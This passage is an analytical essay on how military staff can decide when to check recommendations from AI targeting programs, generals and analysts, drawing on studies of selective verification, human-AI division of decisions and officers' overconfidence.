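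A Patriot crew with one minute to decide whether a symbol is a missile has little chance to check, and urging them to be more sceptical doesn't give them a way to do so. The useful work has to happen earlier, by making a check faster or deciding what the crew should do without one.

### When the checker does not bear the harm

The person who decides whether to check often bears little of the harm from a mistake. If an officer feels a tenth of a 100-unit loss, checking seems worthwhile to them only when the source is right less than 67% of the time, but the force needs a check whenever the source is right less than 96.7% of the time. Huang and colleagues show that workers can therefore check too little for their institution even if they have no automation bias and weigh their own costs and benefits correctly.

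In their model, a small change in the worker's ability or the AI's accuracy can make a worker stop checking, so a better AI can leave more mistakes in the finished work. With the standard check and a loss of 100 units per mistake, the worker checks if the AI is right 96% of the time, and 1.6% of the results still contain an uncaught mistake (0.04 × 0.4). If the AI improves to 97%, checking no longer seems worthwhile and 3% of the results are wrong. The effort the worker saves is worth more than the loss from the extra mistakes. But if the force's actual loss is 1,000 units per mistake, it is worse off with the better AI.

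Overrating the AI makes this problem worse in the model, and limited time can make thorough checking impossible. A tired officer at the end of a shift therefore shouldn't have to decide what to check. A commander can set the threshold for the whole force and provide the people to meet it.

Huang and colleagues also find that rewarding visible checks makes workers check more. Armed forces should be careful with such rewards, because officers who already certify training that never took place could also certify checks they never made. A safer scheme would reward officers for each planted mistake they find and penalise them for rejecting sound advice.

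### Spot checks on confident advice

If staff skip every check above a confidence threshold, they will not learn when the source becomes less reliable. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking language models' work that addresses this problem. A low-effort automatic score rates each answer. The system accepts high-scoring answers, rejects low-scoring ones and sends the rest for a more demanding check. It also sends a few randomly chosen high-scoring and low-scoring answers for that check, and adjusts the thresholds according to the results.

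In experiments, the method substantially reduced checking. When the system ran the compute-heavy check on every step of small Sudoku puzzles, it solved 44.2% of them with 5.32 checks per puzzle. Selective checking solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and the lightweight score alone solved only 33.6%. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores were less decisive. Selective checking reached 60% accuracy on these with two checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks.

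A headquarters can detect a drop in a program's reliability by checking a small sample of its recommendations. Suppose a program's most confident recommendations used to be right 99% of the time, but that figure has fallen to 90% without anyone noticing. If staff check 50 of these recommendations at random and catch 60% of the mistakes among them, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the figure is still 99%, that chance is about 26%. Finding one mistake therefore justifies checking another 50 recommendations but doesn't justify abandoning the program.

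Staff should thoroughly check some confident recommendations, chosen at random so that nobody can predict which ones will escape scrutiny. This is a sensible way to apply the advice to check confident sources harder. An officer need not examine every confident recommendation more closely than every doubtful one, since that would put most of the effort where there are the fewest mistakes to find.

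### The fact-checking experiment

The economics paper *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested how people and an AI should divide decisions according to the AI's confidence. In an online experiment, Americans judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The researchers generated the AI's probabilities with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and calibrated them against the known answers.

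In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so they added useful information. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

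Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it gave a probability of 100% than on one it gave 50%. So people can examine confident advice less and still overrule it too often. The researchers estimated that the reduced effort did only modest damage to what participants found out for themselves.

The larger problem was that participants trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their tendency to undervalue the AI would have added only 0.1 points. This may not hold for professionals, since an earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern.

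The second stage, with 2,000 new participants, tested five ways of dividing the work. The table also includes the result of letting the AI decide everything.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, shown the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, shown one of three broad levels of probability | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
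| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's probability estimate. Showing people the estimate in those cases made no clear difference, because a probability near 50% gives them little information. Most of the benefit came from choosing whether the AI or a person should decide each case.

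Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if people responded to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, as they had to GPT-4o. Working alone with web access, the model was right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its probabilities and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of cases between people and the model would send 13.9% to people and raise accuracy to 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points above the model alone. Having people decide every case can therefore reduce accuracy, even when they see good advice.

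A developer might want to exaggerate the AI's confidence so that people follow it more. The researchers calculate that this would fail once people learned to discount the exaggeration. Accuracy would then be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest confidence figures.

### From fact-checking to lethal decisions

The experiment supports doubting a confident source less, provided the source's confidence is calibrated. But the experiment's cut-offs are far too low for a strike. The AI decided alone that a statement was true once its probability passed 69%, because the experiment counted both kinds of mistake as equally bad and people did no better. If a force attacked every target rated at 70%, 30 of every 100 attacks would hit the wrong target, and nobody could reverse them.

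Whether a person should check a program's answer depends on the harm a mistake would do, as well as on the program's confidence. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, a commander should strike only when the chance that the target is real exceeds 90%. Software could then remove doubtful targets from a list automatically, while a person thoroughly checked every proposed strike. For a ship under missile attack, wrongly holding fire may be the worse mistake, so the commander may need to let the software fire automatically and have a person check decisions to hold fire.

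People would also need something useful to add. The participants could search the web, and an officer reviewing a strike would likewise need evidence that the program had not used.

An enemy creates a further problem, because the experiment used statements whose authors were not trying to fool the AI. Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can recalibrate an AI when its data change slowly. But an enemy can change the data overnight. Suppose a program makes 100 launcher detections a week at 98% confidence, and two are wrong. The enemy then puts out 25 dummies that also score 98%. Now 27 of 125 detections are wrong, so the program is right only 78% of the time but still displays 98% confidence.

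More errors make checking more valuable only if the check can find them. Another overhead photograph may reveal almost none of the dummy vehicles, however many there are. Watching whether a vehicle ever moves or gives off heat would be a better check. Staff should also treat a sudden increase in confident detections as a reason to spot-check more often.

The method of Kiyani and colleagues may help here, because its guarantee holds even if new cases don't resemble old ones. But it keeps errors near a chosen rate only on average and over time, and it needs a resource-intensive check that gives the right answer. Its thresholds adjust after mistakes come to light, which is much less acceptable in an air campaign than in Sudoku. An acceptable average could also hide a high error rate for one kind of target, such as buildings that have changed use.

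The law also limits how commanders can use this calculation. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have joined but the United States has not, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilian, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A commander bound by the protocol can use the calculation to justify extra checks or to decide which to do first, but not to skip a feasible one.

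### A general, an analyst and a program

The same test applies to people and machines. If a general, an intelligence analyst and a targeting program each give a judgement with 90% confidence, the officer should ask how often such a source has been right at that level of confidence, how reliable the check on the judgement is, and how much harm a mistake would do.

The best large set of data on senior officers' judgements shows overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials, from over 40 NATO allies and partners, at colleges that train officers of about colonel's rank. The officials estimated the chance that statements about international affairs were true, such as the claim that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90% likely were true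 only about 58% of the time. The officials were about as overconfident as members of the public who took the same survey.

The officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 points, while the error for statements they rated 90% likely was about 33 points. A general who is 90% sure that a plan will work may therefore deserve more scepticism than one who is 90% sure that it will fail. But the officials were giving quick survey answers, not judging a plan they had studied for weeks, so 58% is only a starting point for assessing a 90% estimate from a general with no track record.

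Analysts can do much better. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined over 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made over about six years, and found them well calibrated. The analysts tended to be too cautious when they erred. An officer who knew this record should take a 90% forecast from the unit at face value or even a little higher. Discounting it like the general's claim would make the officer's belief less accurate.

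For a program working in unfamiliar conditions, the US Air Force's missile-recognition test suggests a figure of perhaps 25%.

| Source that is "90% sure" | Reliability suggested by the record | Harm prevented by the standard check |
|---|---|---|
| General with no personal record | 58% | 25 units |
| Analyst from the Canadian unit | 90% | 6 units |
| Program used in unfamiliar conditions | 25% | 45 units |

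With 100 units at stake, the standard check is worth its cost of 2 units for all three sources. Now suppose a more thorough check costs 10 units and catches 80% of mistakes. For the extra 8 units, it would prevent a further 15 units of harm for the program, 8.4 for the general and 2 for the analyst. The thorough check is therefore worthwhile for the program and, narrowly, for the general, while the standard check is the better choice for the analyst.

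Rank legitimately affects the calculation in one way: the authority gradient makes a checker less likely to report mistakes in a general's claim. If a captain would find 60% of the mistakes but report only half of those, the check would catch 30%. This lowers the check's value in the formula, but the right response is to appoint a checker who can speak freely.

Before staff apply the test to anyone, they may have to get a clear statement of how confident that person is. In 1961 American military planners put the Bay of Pigs landing's chance of success at about 30%. The Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds.

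### Questioning everyone without doubting everyone equally

A rule that anyone may question any source still allows the depth of the check to vary. Asking "How often have you been right about this?" takes less than a minute. Suppose 100 units are at stake, asking uses up 0.05 units, and the question exposes only one mistake in ten. Asking is still worthwhile if the source is right less than 99.5% of the time, which is true of almost everyone in a headquarters, including the commander.

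Letting anyone ask questions also protects correct minority views. *AI-Augmented Research* models a field in which some papers repeat an AI's answer and the rest are careful, independent work. If the careful papers are right 80% of the time, most papers will still be correct when the AI is wrong, as long as fewer than 37.5% of all papers repeat its answer. If reviewers reject half of the careful papers that disagree with the AI, that limit drops to about 17%. A headquarters would be vulnerable in the same way if it accepted agreement with a trusted program but demanded extra proof from everyone who disagreed.

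Telling staff to be more sceptical of everything is a poor substitute for adjusting scepticism to the confidence of the source. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that general instructions to beware of overconfidence may make analysts underconfident and their assessments less informative. Two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among the officials in the NATO survey, 96% of whom would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. The Canadian analysts were already too cautious, so the same training could have made their forecasts worse. Instructors therefore need to know whether a group is overconfident or underconfident before trying to correct it.

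When staff do this reasoning should depend on how much time they have. Planners choosing a port can look up the source's record, ask for a second opinion and send an engineer. An air defence crew with one minute cannot estimate reliability, catch rates and harm, so their commander has to do it beforehand and tell them when to fire, hold or call for help, based on the displayed confidence and the kind of target. Staff can challenge these rules for weeks before a missile appears, and they should review them whenever a spot check finds more mistakes than expected.
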